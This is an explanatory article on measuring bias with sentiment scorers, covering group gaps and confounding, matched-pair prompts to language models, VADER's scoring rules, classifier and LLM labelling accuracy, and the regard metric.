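# Detecting bias in text and in AI models with sentiment analysis

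## What sentiment analysis is and what counts as bias in text

Sentiment analysis uses computer programs, called scorers, to measure how positive or negative a piece of text is. A scorer outputs a sentiment score, which is sometimes a label such as "negative" and often a number from -1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Companies use these scores to track what customers think of them. Researchers also compare the scores of texts about different groups of people, to see whether doctors, police officers, newspapers or AI systems write less favourably about some groups than about others.

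Sentiment analysis works on unstructured text, meaning ordinary prose that nobody has sorted into fields, such as clinical notes, police reports, news articles or a chatbot's answers. It is one of the tasks of natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle such text. A language model is an NLP program that has learned word patterns from a large collection of documents, called its training text. Many such models can use those patterns to continue a passage or answer a question. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a large model's training text at anywhere from hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words).

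The word "sentiment" is slightly misleading. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, traces the term to early work on customer reviews, where the goal was to find the writer's opinion of the product. In other kinds of writing, the writer's opinion can differ from how good or bad the subject is. Mohammad's example is a speaker who mentions that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is bad, but the speaker may be a newsreader expressing no feelings about it. Whoever builds a scorer has to decide beforehand how to treat such sentences, which cause much of the difficulty in using sentiment scores as evidence of bias.

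### From film reviews to questions of bias

People tried to measure opinion long before they had computer programs to do it. Mäntylä, Graziotin and Kuutila (2016), in *The Evolution of Sentiment Analysis*, collected 6,996 papers on the subject. The oldest, from 1940, is about a technique for public-opinion research, and three others from the 1940s are studies of opinion in Japan, Italy and Czechoslovakia around the end of World War II. Computer-based work grew rapidly only after the web held large amounts of opinionated text, and 99% of the papers appeared after 2004. Product reviews were the main source of text at first, but social media overtook them around 2014.

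Two papers from 2002 did much to start the modern field. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* tried to predict from the wording alone whether the writers of 410 online reviews recommended the cars, banks, films and holiday destinations they reviewed. The program was right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "recommended". *Thumbs up?*, by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, used only film reviews, half of them positive. Word lists that two graduate students drew up from intuition classified 58% and 64% of the reviews correctly. Programs that learned from labelled examples reached about 83%.

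Reviews were convenient for sentiment analysis because the reviewer's own rating provides a correct answer to check the score against. Police reports and doctors' notes have no such rating, so anyone using the method on them has to check its scores against human judgement instead.

By 2019 researchers were using sentiment scorers on text written by language models. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, had models complete openings such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" and compared the results. They also proposed measuring regard, the attitude a text shows towards the person it mentions, because that can differ from the text's overall tone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, includes a similar comparison for race. It reports the sentiment of the words that appeared disproportionately often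 with each racial term in the output of seven models. "Asian" ranked highest in three of the seven and "Black" lowest in five.

### The four steps

Nearly all of this work follows the same procedure. An invented company that wants to know whether its managers write fairly about women would go about it like this:

1. Collect the texts. The company gathers last year's 400 written staff appraisals.
2. Identify the group. Personnel records show that 200 appraisals are about women and 200 about men. Researchers without such records look for identity terms, which are words, phrases or names that signal membership of a group, such as "Muslim", "deaf" or a typically female first name.
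3. Score each text. "A pleasure to work with" might get +0.8 and "missed every deadline" -0.6.
4. Compare the groups. The women's appraisals average +0.32 and the men's +0.44.

The difference of 0.12 is a group gap, measured here as a difference in average score. A group gap can also be measured as a difference in the share of texts that count as negative, and the two measures can give different results. If managers wrote slightly less warmly about women but stayed polite, women's average score would drop, but the share of their appraisals that count as negative would not change.

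The second step involves an easily missed choice, since a text can be about members of a group, addressed to them, or written by them. For example, an appraisal is about an employee, a customer-service email is addressed to a customer, and a post that a hate-speech filter wrongly flags may be written by a Black user. Studies of unfavourable writing need texts about group members or addressed to them. Texts written by group members matter mostly when testing whether the scorer itself is fair.

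The procedure works on writing by people and by language models. To study people's writing, researchers use whatever documents exist. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias in New York Times* (2024), for instance, compares the sentiment of New York Times and Fox News articles according to the racial group they mention. To study a language model, researchers prompt it to generate texts, as many as they can pay for. This difference greatly affects what they can conclude from a gap in sentiment.

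### Three things that go by the name of bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP systems and found that they used the word for very different things, often without explaining who is harmed or how. Even among papers on sentiment and closely related tools, "racial bias" could mean that typically African American names are closer to unpleasant words in a model's internal representation of language, that a sentiment tool gives different scores to sentences containing those names, or that a toxicity detector rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive.

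For sentiment analysis it helps to keep three meanings apart:

- Unequal treatment: people or models write about, or to, one group less favourably than another in comparable circumstances.
- Reproduced association: a language model repeats a link between a group and certain words or ideas that was present in its training text.
- Scorer bias: the scorer's output or error rate depends on the group, and not on what the text says about it.

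All three can produce the same 0.12, and they can occur together, since a model may well treat a group worse because of the text it was trained on. But each requires different evidence, and a company would waste money retraining its managers if the fault lay in its scorer.

### Why a gap alone does not show unequal treatment

Suppose the invented company has two departments. Appraisals from the complaints desk often mention angry customers and refunds, whichever employee they describe, while those from the design studio often mention prizes.

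| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints desk | 120 appraisals, average +0.20 | 40 appraisals, average +0.20 |
| Design studio | 80 appraisals, average +0.50 | 160 appraisals, average +0.50 |
| Whole company | 200 appraisals, average +0.32 | 200 appraisals, average +0.44 |

Within each department the managers' appraisals of women and men score the same. The whole gap comes from who works where.

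Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone scored text by computer. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) counts it as discrimination when a member of one racial group is treated less favourably than a "similarly situated" member of another and is harmed as a result. The key condition is that the two people are similarly situated. The Council warns that large and lasting differences in outcomes are not direct evidence of discrimination, because past exclusion or other factors may also be at work. To identify discrimination, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same person had he or she been white. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so they have to infer it.

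A gap in sentiment between groups can appear without hostility toward either. When DeepMind tested its language model Gopher, prompts containing the word "White" led to text with low sentiment, while prompts naming no race led to slightly positive text. This is poor evidence that the model was hostile to white people. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that the nouns accompanying "White" included "racist" and "racism", and suggests that writers treat white as the default and tend to mention it only when race is already the subject. GPT-3's developers gave a similar warning about their own ranking of races by sentiment, since a passage about slavery will score as negative even if it is sympathetic to the enslaved.

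Training text shows the same pattern. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte collection of documents for training language models, reports the average sentiment of words found near phrases such as "black man" or "white woman". The average was negative for every racial group and lowest, at -0.15, for "black". The paper suggests that news stories may be partly responsible, because they often use such phrases to describe suspects. That would explain why every average was negative, but it does less to explain why the average for "black" was the lowest. The words most distinctive of "black" included "criminal" and "scary", but also "unarmed" and "civil", which presumably come in part from reports of police shootings and writing about civil rights. The average alone cannot distinguish sympathetic coverage of bad events from unsympathetic coverage of people.

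The obvious remedy is to compare within each department or topic, but this can also mislead. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City to illustrate two opposite errors in estimating discrimination: leaving out a relevant factor, and adjusting for one that ought not to count. In the company, ignoring the department is the first error. Comparing only within departments is the second if managers send women to the complaints desk for no good reason, because the comparison hides that unfairness.

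News coverage raises the same difficulty. More than 60% of Fox News articles on disease were associated with Asian people, against 34.7% in the New York Times. Adjusting for topic would give a fairer reading of how each outlet writes about Asian people in a given kind of story, but it would hide how often Fox News brings them up in stories about disease. Deciding which circumstances are comparable is therefore a judgement about fairness, which researchers have to make before they can draw conclusions from the scores.

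A group gap of zero doesn't prove fairness either. If the women in the company had done better work than the men but their appraisals had scored the same, the managers would have treated the two groups unequally.

### Matched pairs

Researchers can avoid the argument over which circumstances to adjust for by making them identical. In housing research, investigators send otherwise comparable pairs of people, one Black and one white, to the same estate agents and record how the agents treat each person. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran nationwide studies of this kind in 1977, 1989 and 2000. The equivalent for text is a matched pair, which is two texts or prompts that are identical except for the identity term.

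Language models suit this method very well. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 an opening about "my friend", changed only the friend's occupation, and generated 1,000 continuations for each version. The continuations about a baker were more positive than those about an accountant. The same swap works with countries and personal names. No one can do this with last year's appraisals, because the manager who wrote about Maria cannot go back and write about an identical employee named Mark. Researchers can give managers invented work records under different names, but how managers respond in an experiment is only indirect evidence of bias in the real appraisals.

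When prompts differ only in the identity term, a difference in sentiment scores can be attributed to that term, but it isn't necessarily unfavourable treatment. Gopher's result for "White" came from prompts built on fixed templates, and the low score still reflected what people discuss when they use the word. To tell whether a group is treated unfavourably, someone has to read the output or measure something closer to attitude than overall tone.

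### Associations a model has learned

The usual view is that a gap in a model's writing comes from its training data. The GPT-3 paper says that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". In one of its tests, the model was more likely to follow an occupation with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. Some of that may reflect who held those jobs in the documents the model learned from, so a reproduced association is not automatically an error. It can still do harm when the model writes about a particular woman.

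A model can also exaggerate patterns in its training data. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) cites a set of captioned images in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women. Standard models trained on those images identified the person as a woman 63% of the time. A gap in a model's output therefore doesn't establish the size of the gap in its training text, or even that there was one. Showing that the bias came from the training text requires examining that text as well.

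### Errors that differ by group

All of this assumes that the scores are right. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often they are. Sensitivity is the share of truly negative texts that the scorer marks as negative. Specificity is the share of the other texts that it does not mark as negative.

Turney's test on 120 film reviews, half of them unfavourable, shows why one overall accuracy figure is not enough. The program marked 45 of the 60 unfavourable reviews as negative, a sensitivity of 75%. It correctly left only 34 of the 60 favourable reviews unmarked, a specificity of about 57%. The overall accuracy of 66% does not show that the program mistook favourable reviews for negative ones more often than the reverse. Turney attributed this tendency to reviewers describing unpleasant scenes, which good films often contain. The program gave one five-star review of *The Matrix* a lower score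 because it praised a villain who seemed "even more evil".

A scorer that makes such mistakes equally often for every group makes a comparison less clear, but one that makes them more often for one group can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the company has 100 appraisals of deaf employees and 100 of hearing employees, and 20 in each set are truly negative. The scorer has a sensitivity of 75% for both groups, so it catches 15 in each set. But it scores the word "deaf" as slightly negative, and its specificity is 80% for deaf employees and 90% for hearing employees. It therefore wrongly marks 16 of the 80 acceptable appraisals in the first set as negative, and 8 of the 80 in the second. The company sees 31% negative appraisals for deaf employees and 23% for hearing employees, a gap caused by the scorer and not by the managers.

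Shah and colleagues call a difference of this kind an error disparity. Under their definition, adapted from research on standardised school tests, a program is biased if it gives systematically different predictions for groups who are "in fact identical" on the thing it is meant to predict. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 real scorers and found that most do this, giving slightly but consistently higher emotional-intensity scores to sentences associated with one race or one gender. Shah and colleagues add that bias in this sense depends on how a program is used. A scorer whose errors are similar across groups on film reviews may not be so on appraisals, so before trusting the 0.12, the company would need people to read and label a separate sample of its own appraisals for each group.

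## How a text gets a sentiment score and how often the score is wrong

Scorers come in three main kinds. Some add up values from a list of words, some learn from examples that people have labelled, and some are general-purpose language models that a researcher asks for a label. Their accuracy ranges from worse than giving every text the same label to about as good as a human expert's, depending on the scorer and the text.

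### Word lists and rules

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced a free sentiment scorer of the same name for social media posts. Researchers still use it to look for bias. For example, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) used it to score career advice from language models, to see whether their tone changes with the user's age, gender and nationality.

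VADER uses a lexicon, a list of words that each have a positive or negative value. Hutto and Gilbert collected more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons and paid people to rate them from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings per item. They dropped items that averaged zero or on which the raters differed widely, which left about 7,500. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. Words not on the list count as zero.

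The program then adjusts these values for context. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact rules:

- Intensifiers: "very" or "extremely" just before a listed word moves its value 0.293 further from zero, and "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little weaker if other words stand in between.
- Capitals: a listed word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
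- Negation: "not", "never" or a similar word among the three words before a listed word multiplies its value by -0.74. "Not good" is therefore negative, but less strongly than "good" is positive.
- "But": the program halves the values of words before "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
- Exclamation marks: each one, up to four, moves the total 0.292 further from zero.

Several of these numbers come from an experiment in which Hutto and Gilbert wrote variations of 30 tweets, changing only the punctuation, capitals or intensifiers, and asked 30 people to rate how strong the sentiment was. Capitals, for instance, raised the average rating by 0.733.

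Finally, VADER adds up the adjusted values and converts the total, *s*, into a score between -1 and +1:

score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

The denominator is always larger than *s*, so the score can approach 1 but never reach it. A total of 1 gives a score of 0.25, a total of 4 gives 0.72 and a total of 10 gives 0.93.

One of Hutto and Gilbert's own examples is easy to score by hand: "The food here is great, but the service is horrible."

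| | "great" | "horrible" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the lexicon | +3.1 | -2.5 | +0.6 |
| After the "but" rule | +1.55 | -3.75 | -2.2 |

The score is -2.2 / √(4.84 + 15), or -0.49. Without the "but" rule, it would be +0.15. With the two opinions in the opposite order ("The service is horrible, but the food here is great"), it would be +0.66.

Researchers use different cut-offs to turn a score into a label. Hutto and Gilbert called anything between -0.05 and +0.05 neutral, and *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) still counts scores from 0.05 upwards as positive. The program's documentation, VADER's *About the Scoring*, gives -0.5 and +0.5 as typical, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) requires more than 0.5 for a positive label. Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise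 of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, used -0.1 and +0.1. The restaurant sentence is negative by the narrow cut-offs and neutral by the wide ones. The choice of cut-offs doesn't affect average scores, but it can greatly change the share of texts that count as negative, so such shares are hard to compare between studies.

Two other scorers of this type appear often in the literature. TextBlob is a free program that gives a text one score for how positive it is and another for how subjective it is. SentiWordNet is a lexicon that gives each meaning of a word its own positive, negative and neutral scores, so it can in principle distinguish the "catch" in a contract from a fisherman's catch.

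### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts already labeled positive, neutral or negative. For each text, it predicts a label, compares it with the right one and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right label more probable. After many rounds, the developer stops adjusting the weights and runs the classifier on new texts.

In the simplest version, the fitted model is a weight for each word. Suppose training on old staff appraisals produced a weight of +1.2 for "reliable", -2.0 for "late" and zero for everything else. "Reliable but often late" then totals -0.8. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(-total)), turns this into a probability of 0.31 that the appraisal is positive. The weights resemble the scores in a lexicon, except that they come from labelled texts and not from ratings of single words. The classifier can therefore learn that "late"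 is a criticism in appraisals, even if it means little elsewhere.

Most current classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. *A Comprehensive Review on Sentiment Analysis* (Kumar, Roy and colleagues, 2023) explains that BERT uses the context on both sides of a word. BERT first learns general patterns from unlabelled text, and developers then train it further on labelled examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning.

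The classifier outputs a probability for each label, such as 0.70 negative, 0.20 neutral and 0.10 positive. Researchers who want one number often subtract the negative probability from the positive one, which here gives -0.60. This number looks like a VADER score, but it reflects how certain the classifier is of the label, not how strong the sentiment is. A mild complaint and a furious one can both get a probability of 0.99 for "negative".

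Errors in a classifier's training labels limit its accuracy. Li and colleagues tested a classifier trained on 143,903 tweets about Covid-19 that another program had labeled, so it had learned partly to copy that program's mistakes. The set of possible labels also affects accuracy. SiEBERT, one of the classifiers in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, has no neutral label, so it must label even a purely factual sentence positive or negative.

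### Prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no extra training. The researcher gives it an instruction and a text, and it outputs a label or a number. The instruction can be as short as a request to choose between "negative", "neutral" and "positive". Li and colleagues used a longer one with definitions of the three labels and rules for unclear cases that experts had written for human labellers. Adding a few labelled examples to the instruction raised accuracy by up to 3 percentage points.

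The main drawback of scoring text with a language model is that the same question can get different answers, because these models normally choose their words partly at random. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate one restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, on both sides of the midpoint. They also asked another model, Mixtral, for a label in one prompt and a number in another, and it gave fairly high numbers to some reviews that it labelled negative.

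Researchers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but even the lowest value doesn't always remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two OpenAI models changed their verdicts when they judged the same material again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The design of a labelling task usually affects a model's labels more than random variation between runs does. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, which require judgements similar to those in sentiment analysis. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they repeated the same task with the same model, the median kappa was 0.91.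 When they changed the design, for instance by asking about both kinds of language at once, it fell to 0.76. Kappa for agreement with the majority human label was only 0.54. Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share of these tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Even rewording a prompt can change the results. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had GPT-4o mini sort questions by the type of answer they called for. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the prompts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging a prompt's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms changed them by only about 3. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), adding classification rules, standard label wording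 or a role for the model improved agreement with people by only 1 to 3 points each. But those are averages over many prompts, studies and models, so some individual prompts could still do badly.

Liu reduced this variation by using several differently worded prompts and taking the majority answer. With ten prompts, the variation fell by 90% and accuracy rose by about 9%. Repeating a single prompt is less useful, because it evens out random variation but can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), taking the majority of GPT-4o mini's repeated answers gave worse results on one sentiment benchmark than the ordinary prompt did.

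The confidence a model reports when asked does not reliably identify the doubtful cases. Reiter and colleagues found that it predicted whether the model would repeat its answer better than it predicted whether people would agree with the answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 gave useful confidence figures when its prompt included examples, but the smaller o3-mini almost always reported a confidence above 0.8.

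### How far people agree

Accuracy means agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about sentiment. Mohammad notes that they agree considerably less about sentiment than about a word's grammatical role. Because cultures differ, words such as "dating" and "alcohol" can seem much more negative in some parts of the world than in others.

Li and colleagues had five experts with doctorates label 400 posts from two online forums for people with lung conditions. The experts had first practised on 400 other posts and agreed on written rules. Even so, their agreement was only moderate, with an overall kappa of 0.59 for one forum and 0.52 for the other.

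For two labellers, the formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

In the asthma forum, the two experts who agreed most gave 82% of posts the same label, for a kappa of 0.71. In the other forum, the same two experts agreed on 86% of posts, but kappa was lower, at 0.67, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement works out to about 38% in the asthma forum and 58% in the other, where it was higher because most posts were positive.

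When experts disagree this much, the "correct" label is often just the majority opinion, and a score that differs from it may still be reasonable. A more informative test is whether a scorer disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. In Li and colleagues' study, the language models' agreement with individual experts was not significantly different from the experts' agreement with one another, but adding VADER as a sixth labeller lowered the overall kappa for the asthma forum from 0.59 to 0.41.

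In the original VADER paper, VADER achieved an F1 score of 0.96 on about 4,200 tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. F1 combines the share of texts given a label that deserve it with the share of texts deserving the label that get it. The right answer for each tweet was the average rating of 20 people. VADER scored higher partly because its word values are also averages, whereas any one person's opinions differ from the average. The result shows that VADER predicted the typical reaction to a tweet well, but not that it understood tweets better than people do.

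### Accuracy against human labels

Scorers have become much more accurate. In 2014, Hutto and Gilbert put the best accuracy for sorting single sentences into positive and negative at around 80%. With a neutral category added, accuracy on social media posts was usually between 60% and 70%. In *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), Poria, Hazarika and colleagues reported nearly perfect results on some standard sets of reviews, but argued that the problem was still far from solved.

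*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compared all three kinds of scorer on 2,264 sentences from financial news. People with financial expertise had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the share of sentences each scorer labelled correctly.

| Scorer | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | 54.3% |
| VADER | Word list and rules | 57.1% |
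| Loughran-McDonald | Word list for finance | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | Prompted model | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Prompted model | 82.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | Prompted model | 88.7% |
| FinBERT-Tone | Trained classifier | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Prompted model | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Prompted model | 93.6% |
| FinBERT | Trained classifier | 97.2% |
| FinancialBERT | Trained classifier | 98.9% |
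| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Trained classifier | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Trained classifier | 99.9% |

About 61% of the sentences were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten both VADER and TextBlob. The near-perfect figures at the bottom are inflated because the top two classifiers had been trained on these same sentences. FinBERT-Tone had not been trained on them, and Bisharat and Hean consider it a fairer comparison. It did about as well as Qwen, a small model that anyone can run on their own computer. All the figures are also somewhat too high because the test included only sentences on which every human labeller agreed.

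The patient forum posts that Li and colleagues tested were harder to score because they were longer and often expressed mixed feelings. The language models matched the experts' majority label on 81% to 89% of posts. Older methods, including VADER and classifiers trained on tweets, matched it on 48% to 72%. The classifiers did much worse than those tested on financial news, probably because they had been trained on a different kind of writing. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) also found that transformers reproduced human labels on news articles much better than word lists did.

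Sensitivity and specificity are again more informative than overall accuracy. On the asthma forum posts, o3 with examples in its prompt was 87% accurate. The published figures imply that it caught 46 of the 54 negative posts (85% sensitivity) and wrongly marked 13 of the other 146 as negative (91% specificity). Even at that accuracy, 13 of the 59 posts it called negative (22%) were not negative.

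A scorer can also be highly accurate without measuring what a researcher wants to know. Bisharat and Hean also scored 221 company earnings announcements, and no scorer's results were significantly related to the next day's share price, even for the classifiers that had labelled nearly every test sentence correctly. An employer faces a similar problem if a scorer rates the tone of appraisals perfectly but tone has little to do with who gets promoted.

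### Where scorers commonly go wrong

Negation causes trouble when the negative word is far from the word it affects. Hutto and Gilbert found that checking the three preceding words catches nearly 90% of cases. VADER correctly gives "Her work is not good" a negative score, -0.34, but it gives "I do not think that her work is good" +0.44 because "not" is too far from "good". Transformers can connect distant words, so they are less prone to this mistake.

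Sarcasm is difficult for every kind of scorer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use the example "Oh great, another rainy day!" VADER scores "great" as strongly positive and raises the score further for the exclamation mark. A language model may detect the sarcasm in one run and miss it in the next. Other complaints express frustration without any openly negative words, as in Mohammad's example, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off".

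Sentiment classifiers can also miss polite criticism, which is common in professional writing. A classifier might easily mistake "We would be grateful if she could arrive before noon" in an appraisal for praise. *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) tested four transformer classifiers on customer-service text and found that they reacted strongly to offensive language but overlooked politely worded complaints. They also tended to score neutral texts as too positive or too negative.

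When a writer quotes or reports someone else, the score may reflect that person's opinion instead of the writer's. If a doctor writes "She says the last clinic was horrible", VADER scores the sentence -0.54, although the doctor has expressed no opinion of the patient or the clinic. In a positive example from Mohammad, Drew remarks that Jamie could not stop gushing about a television episode, but Drew may have hated it.

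Factual accounts of bad events, like the newsreader's remark about Syria, often score as negative too. Police reports and medical notes contain many sentences such as "The officer told the family about the death", and most lexicons give "death" a negative value.

Specialised vocabulary can cause a scorer to confuse good news with bad. In medicine, "The biopsy was negative" is usually good news and "The patient tested positive for HIV" is bad news, but a scorer built for everyday English may score them the other way round. If doctors order such tests more often for one group of patients, this mistake alone can create a gap between the groups' scores. A specialist word list helps only a little. In Bisharat and Hean's test, the list designed for finance was 7 percentage points more accurate than VADER, and the best general-purpose language model was 29 points more accurate than that list.

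VADER is especially unreliable on long documents because it adds up word values without dividing by the length of the text. A text whose only listed word is "okay" scores +0.23. A text with twenty such words scores +0.98, well above the +0.62 for a single "great". If managers wrote about men and women in the same lukewarm tone but wrote longer appraisals of men, the men's appraisals would appear warmer. The "but" rule also goes wrong in long documents, because VADER increases the weight of everything after the first "but", even if that is several pages.

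One solution is to score each sentence separately and take the average. VADER's instructions (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms) mention a demonstration of this for longer texts. Another solution is to control the length, as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did by asking the models for answers of about 120 to 150 words. Neither helps with a document that expresses different opinions about different things. An appraisal that praises an employee and complains about the office computers still gets one score. Poria and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that a document, or even a sentence, conveys a single sentiment towards one subject.

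Sentiment scores are less reliable for text in languages other than English. Most of the research and labelled data are in English, and Kumar and colleagues name Arabic, Hindi and Bangla among the languages that have received less attention. VADER, which uses an English word list, would score the Spanish sentence "El servicio es horrible" as negative because "horrible" is spelled the same in both languages. It would give "El servicio es excelente" a zero, so a set of Spanish reviews could look much more negative than it is.

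### How often scorers disagree

Two scorers often give the same text different labels because they make different mistakes. *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020) tested scorers designed for software developers' messages. The two that best matched human labels agreed with each other on 75% of comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but on only 56% of questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site.

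Most disagreements between scorers are about whether a text is neutral. In *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research* (2018), one scorer called a text positive and another called it negative in at most 3% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone looking for extreme hostility, but less so for anyone looking for slightly cooler writing about one group, because small differences in tone can move a text across the line between neutral and negative.

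The disagreements also follow a pattern. In *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves*, Baumartz, Bagci and colleagues (2024) ran several scorers on tweets, Wikipedia articles and news in English, German and French, then trained a program to identify the scorer from its results. For English, the program's average F1 score was 0.89. Each scorer evidently differs from the others in consistent ways, so scoring more texts with the same one will not make its errors cancel out.

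Labels are more reliable when two scorers agree on them. In the 2020 study of developers' messages, the agreed label was the opposite of the human label in only 2% to 3% of cases. But keeping only those texts would have meant discarding a quarter of the GitHub comments and nearly half of the Stack Overflow questions, probably including many of the subtle cases that a study of bias most needs to examine.

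## The tone of a sentence and the attitude it shows towards a group

A sentence's tone can even be the opposite of the regard it shows for the person it mentions, as in the first two of these examples from Sheng and colleagues. "XYZ" stands for a person from any group.

| Sentence | Tone | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
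| "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor." | Negative | No effect |

The sentence about kindness describes a sad death but gives a good impression of the man who died. The sentence about the pimp is cheerful only because of the friend. The sentence about the murder describes a terrible event but gives readers no reason to think better or worse of the victim.

A text that is sympathetic to a group can get a low sentiment score, for example because it describes slavery. A high score can be just as misleading, because a language model that writes about everyone in a positive tone may still give the women in its texts worse jobs than the men.

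### What regard measures

Sheng and colleagues defined regard as a combination of how positive the language is towards a group and how society perceives the group as a result. In practice, they asked people how a sentence would affect most readers' regard for XYZ. The possible answers were positive, negative, no clear effect, two kinds of mixed effect, and "does not make sense".

Under the labelling guidelines, regard changes only when a sentence gives new information about what the person is like. "XYZ was fired" usually lowers regard because it suggests that XYZ did something wrong, while "XYZ was laid off" usually doesn't because the cause is probably outside XYZ's control. Labellers also had to assume that each sentence was at least partly true.

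Regard partly measures social status. In the guidelines, working as a doctor counts as positive, working as a waitress has no effect and working as an escort counts as negative, even if the sentence contains no praise or criticism. This helps detect a model that gives one group better jobs in the text it generates. But a sympathetic sentence about an escort could still count as negative, and a fair report of a real crime usually will.

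A regard score also combines different kinds of harm. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) links regard to both stereotyping and disparagement, which is language that treats a group as less valuable. A model that often describes women as prostitutes and one that often calls them stupid could get the same regard score, though their developers would have different problems to fix.

### When sentiment is a fair substitute

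To compare sentiment with regard, Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings. Five were about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five were about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as". They filled in each opening with six identity terms (woman, man, Black person, White person, gay person and straight person), which made 60 prompts.

GPT-2 generated 100 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers kept at most one sentence from each continuation. For every prompt, they randomly chose three sentences that VADER scored as positive and three that it scored as negative, 360 in total. They replaced the identity terms with "XYZ" so that the group would not influence the labels. Three people then labelled each sentence for sentiment and regard.

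The labellers agreed about regard roughly as well as they agreed about sentiment. Across all six answers, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.49 for regard and 0.50 for sentiment. For positive, negative and neutral answers alone, it was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment. Agreement about regard was lower in a larger follow-up, *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020), in which people labelled 2,400 texts. The average kappa there was 0.40 for all answers and 0.53 for the three main ones.

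The 2019 comparison used the 302 sentences for which most labellers chose one of the three main answers. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
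| VADER scores and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER scores and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

For respect prompts, sentiment was a very good substitute for regard when people rated the sentiment. These sentences usually describe the person, XYZ, with adjectives that determine both the tone and the impression of that person. Sentences about occupations have more neutral wording, so readers have to know what society thinks of the job to judge regard. VADER and another sentiment scorer both rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

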